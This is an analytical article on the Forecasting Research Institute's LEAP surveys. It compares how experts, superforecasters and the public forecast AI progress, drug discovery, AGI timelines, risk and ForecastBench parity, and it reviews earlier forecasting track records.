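One possible explanation is that forecasters interpreted "AI-discovered" differently. Most high forecasters read the term broadly, and some expected AI to be a standard research tool by 2040. On that reading, someone could give a high forecast by expecting drug companies to adopt AI widely, without expecting AI to transform medicine. Low forecasters were more likely to question whether narrow, older tools would count.

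The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. A quarter gave a central forecast of 15% or less and a quarter gave 70% or more, so a median from fewer than sixty people could easily have been quite different. Delta between superforecasters and experts is 0.23, which means that, if there are no ties, the superforecaster has the higher forecast in about 62 of every 100 pairings of a superforecaster with an expert. That is a much smaller contrast than 45% against 25% suggests.

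Both sides could cite evidence from early trials. AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase 80–90% of the time, compared with a historical 40–65%. In the second phase, about 40% succeeded, no better than other drugs. If they match the historical 58% in the third phase, roughly 20% would pass all three (0.85 × 0.40 × 0.58), compared with 9–15% of other drugs. That advantage alone would not make AI-discovered drugs dominant. Sales are also hard to forecast, because a few very successful drugs earn much of the revenue.

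At least one low forecast seems to come from a misreading. The forecaster started from the claim that AI had discovered 9% of the drugs entering trials and concluded that slightly more than 9% of newly approved drugs would be AI-discovered ten years later. But the 9% in the background text was the proportion of AI drug programmes, out of about 160, that had reached trials. AI's share of all drugs in trials can't be worked out from that figure.

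### Accuracy within the public sample

The public's unusual forecasts could reflect carelessness or confusion. To test this, Murphy and colleagues looked at 832 members of the public who had answered 24 questions in an earlier FRI project. Those questions were about events less than six months away, such as the closing price of Meta's shares on a given day. FRI scored the answers with the pinball loss and compared the more accurate half of the group with the less accurate half.

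The more and less accurate halves were statistically indistinguishable on 50% of the 68 AI forecasts. The more accurate half predicted less progress on 28% and more on 22%. With about 416 people in each half, even a delta of about 0.08 would be statistically significant, so many of these differences could be small.

FRI also correlated each person's earlier accuracy with their AI forecasts. Less accurate people tended to give higher forecasts on electricity, the Millennium Prize, drugs and driverless taxis, and lower ones on AI investment and AI companionship. The correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0.27, accuracy would account for only about 7% of the variation in how people's forecasts rank.

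Less accurate forecasters may therefore have contributed a little to the public's higher forecasts for drug sales in 2027. They do not explain why the public gave lower forecasts than the experts for driverless taxis or for drug sales in 2040. The less accurate forecasters tended to give higher forecasts on those topics, so leaving them out would probably widen the gap. The check is limited because someone can be good at predicting next month's share prices and still know little about AI, but it makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for most of the differences between the public and the experts.

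## The overall pace of AI: a disputed question, later forecasts and track records

In LEAP's first wave, FRI also asked two questions about AI as a whole, one on the pace of progress by 2030 and one on AI's impact on society by 2040. The order of the groups' forecasts differed between the two questions.

Participants read three scenarios for 2030 and divided 100% among them. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society, and robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional human help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the two. Murphy and colleagues report that, on average, the public gave the rapid scenario 26%, experts 23%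 and superforecasters 14%. Experts gave the slow scenario 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

The 2040 question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the US statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 (the century), the Industrial Revolution at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10 (the epoch). Experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least Level 8 and a 32% chance of reaching at least Level 9. The public gave 43% and 22%.

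The public gave the highest figure for rapid progress by 2030 but expected less impact than the experts by 2040. These views are compatible, because AI could improve quickly but change society slowly. However, the 2030 figures are misleading at first glance.

### What the scenario question measured

FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The first version of the paper nevertheless reported the answers as probabilities, so the average expert appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance.

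An example shows why the two can differ. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. FRI scores this question by squared error, which rewards forecasting the average outcome, so 24% is the best answer. If the penalty were the size of the miss, the best answer would be the median outcome, 10%.

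The difference can be much larger. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 25% for rapid progress.

Two readers spotted the mismatch. One argued that if FRI's own researchers had mixed up the two questions, many participants probably had too, especially after reading more than three pages of scenarios. A superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so. FRI corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI defended the format, saying it can score a forecast of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but FRI could also have asked for a probability.

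The words "best match" are a separate problem, because a panelist can choose the rapid scenario without expecting every part of it to come true, and a world with far less progress than the slow scenario still counts as slow. One of the critics thought even the slow scenario was very ambitious for 2030, mainly because of the household robots. Calling such a world "slow" may have led participants to raise their idea of normal progress.

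The correction weakens one of the paper's comparisons. FRI compared the experts' 23% with forecasts like that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The 23% is a predicted vote share, so it doesn't measure how likely experts think such AI is. Evidence that they expect slower progress than company leaders has to come from LEAP's other questions.

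The comparison between groups is more robust, because everyone was predicting the same vote. The public expected more panelists to choose the rapid scenario than superforecasters did. The two groups could have differed in their views of AI, their views of the panel or their reading of the question. Uncertainty may also have raised the public's figure, since someone with no opinion might give each scenario a third. If 29% of the public did so and the rest averaged 23%, like the experts, the public's average would be 26%. The small gap between the public and the experts is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between the public and superforecasters is harder to explain this way, because about 62% of the public would need to have answered evenly.

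### The same scenarios in a second sample

LEAP participants forecast the three scenarios again in February 2026. So did the participants in a separate survey about AI and the economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The published comparison treats both sets of answers as probabilities. These are the medians for the rapid scenario:

| Group | LEAP | Separate survey |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 10% |
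| Superforecasters | 15% | 10% |
| Public | 20% | 19% |

The public's median was at least as high as the experts' in both samples. The averages in the separate survey were 18% for the public, 16% for AI experts, 14% for economists and 13% for superforecasters, the same order as in LEAP's first wave, so the confusing question probably doesn't fully explain the public's relatively high figure.

The experts in the two samples differed more. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the separate survey but only 23% in LEAP. This can't fully explain the gap, because economists alone gave a median of 10% in the separate survey and 20% in LEAP. Most of the LEAP answers came later, and AI progress in the meantime may have changed some minds. The separate survey was also smaller, with 121 experts and 38 superforecasters, versus 231 and 55 in LEAP. Some people may have taken both surveys, since both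 recruited the public through CloudResearch Connect and there are few superforecasters.

The February answers also suggest why the public expects less impact. Participants forecast the share of US adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050. In LEAP, the experts' median was 59.3% overall but 52% if AI progress is rapid, while the public's was 60.5% overall and 60% with rapid progress. The contrast was smaller but in the same direction in the separate survey, with a drop of four points for experts and two for the public. Many members of the public seem to think that even extremely capable AI would leave most people in work. But they expect as much economic growth from rapid progress as experts do. In that scenario, the LEAP medians for annual growth in 2050 were 5% for experts and the public and 3.4% for superforecasters.

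### Forecasts in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question about AI's impact by 2040 in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The table shows the average expected level on Silver's scale among people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
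| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters more than halved their distance from the experts, while the gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from Level 7 to Level 8.

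Wave 8 also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FRI defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

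The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the experts' medians imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it would reach 50% in about 2057.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the scenario forecasts. By the same calculation, experts gave AGI a 20% chance by 2039. Yet in February they gave the same median chance, by 2030, to the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If that scenario came true in full, AGI would very probably exist, so the chance of AGI by 2030 should also be close to 20%. The cost limit and the need for a majority of panelists may explain part of the difference. But many experts probably chose the rapid scenario as the nearest of three descriptions rather than as a literal forecast.

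Another question used a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a software task by how long human experts take to do it, then estimates the longest task an AI model can complete with a given success rate. At the start of the survey, the longest length for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. If each date means the end of the year, the length would have to double about every 13 months to meet the superforecasters' forecast, every two years to meet the experts' and every five years or slightly less to meet the public's.

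For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians.

The public is also less hopeful about what AI will do for people. Among the public, 42% expected AI's overall impact in the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. About 58% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, while 39% of the public thought it would make them worse. But about two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of superforecasters.

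This pessimism does not extend to large accidents and attacks. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The public's median was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. So the public's lower forecasts of AI's impact apply to at least some harms as well as to benefits.

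Wave 9 also used the scenarios to test how much forecasts of catastrophic risk depend on the pace of progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid.

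### When AI would match the superforecasters

In Wave 5, FRI asked when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark that compares AI forecasts with forecasts superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a February 2026 summary, FRI called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on this question.

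Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Many participants who gave early dates also thought that an AI win would mean little. The humans had answered their questions in 2024 and AI systems were now answering different ones, so FRI had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions were about weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps. New AI entries arrived every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck. FRI covered these doubts in its full report, but its summary said only that people debated the achievement's significance.

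The objection is fair, and it affects the group comparison. Superforecasters may have given the earliest date partly because they knew more about the benchmark's weaknesses, rather than because they expected more from AI.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, made by Cassi AI, was 0.41, far above the 0.05 cut-off for significance, though such a test cannot prove that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead, and it planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn.

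In February, Good Judgment pointed out that superforecasters were well ahead of AI systems on questions taken from prediction platforms, scoring 0.40 against 0.59 for the best AI system (lower is better). By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on these questions.

In its reply, *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment argued that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which are more accurate. It also suspected AI systems of copying market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying could explain good results on questions from prediction markets, but not on ForecastBench's other questions, which FRI generates from data series. AI had already matched the superforecasters on those questions in May.

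Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest that avoids the problem of the old baseline by using current human forecasts. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals outscored every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In November 2026, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

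These results don't settle the Wave 5 question, because matching the superforecasters is not the same as beating them. But they do suggest that the public's forecast of 2033 is much too late, and that the experts' forecast of 2030 is probably too late as well.

### Track records

FRI has a longer record for comparing experts and superforecasters. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations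 below the median participant, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
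| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. This may reflect optimism about technology in their own field rather than knowledge of AI, because experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters on the tournament's climate questions, and less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts overestimated it by more. If experts tend to be optimistic in this way, they will look better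 than superforecasters when progress is fast and worse when it is slow.

Even experts and superforecasters were individually less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports LEAP's use of group medians.

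Participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of the chance of human extinction and other long-term dangers, so it was little help in deciding whose estimates of those risks to trust. LEAP may have the same limit when it uses questions about 2026 or 2027 to judge forecasts for 2040 and beyond.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has not yet published overall accuracy scores for LEAP's three groups, but a few early outcomes are available. In Wave 4, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. GPT-5.2 was tested on only 15 problems, of which it solved five.

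Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more of these forecasts with what happened. Todd, a LEAP panel member who had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that experts did better but still expected too little. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

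Early results like these can exaggerate how much the forecasts underestimated progress. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time, but can't prove too high until the year is over. The questions about 2025 don't have this problem because their deadline has passed. Forecasts for those questions were also too low. Participants underestimated progress on FrontierMath, and Todd reports that most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.
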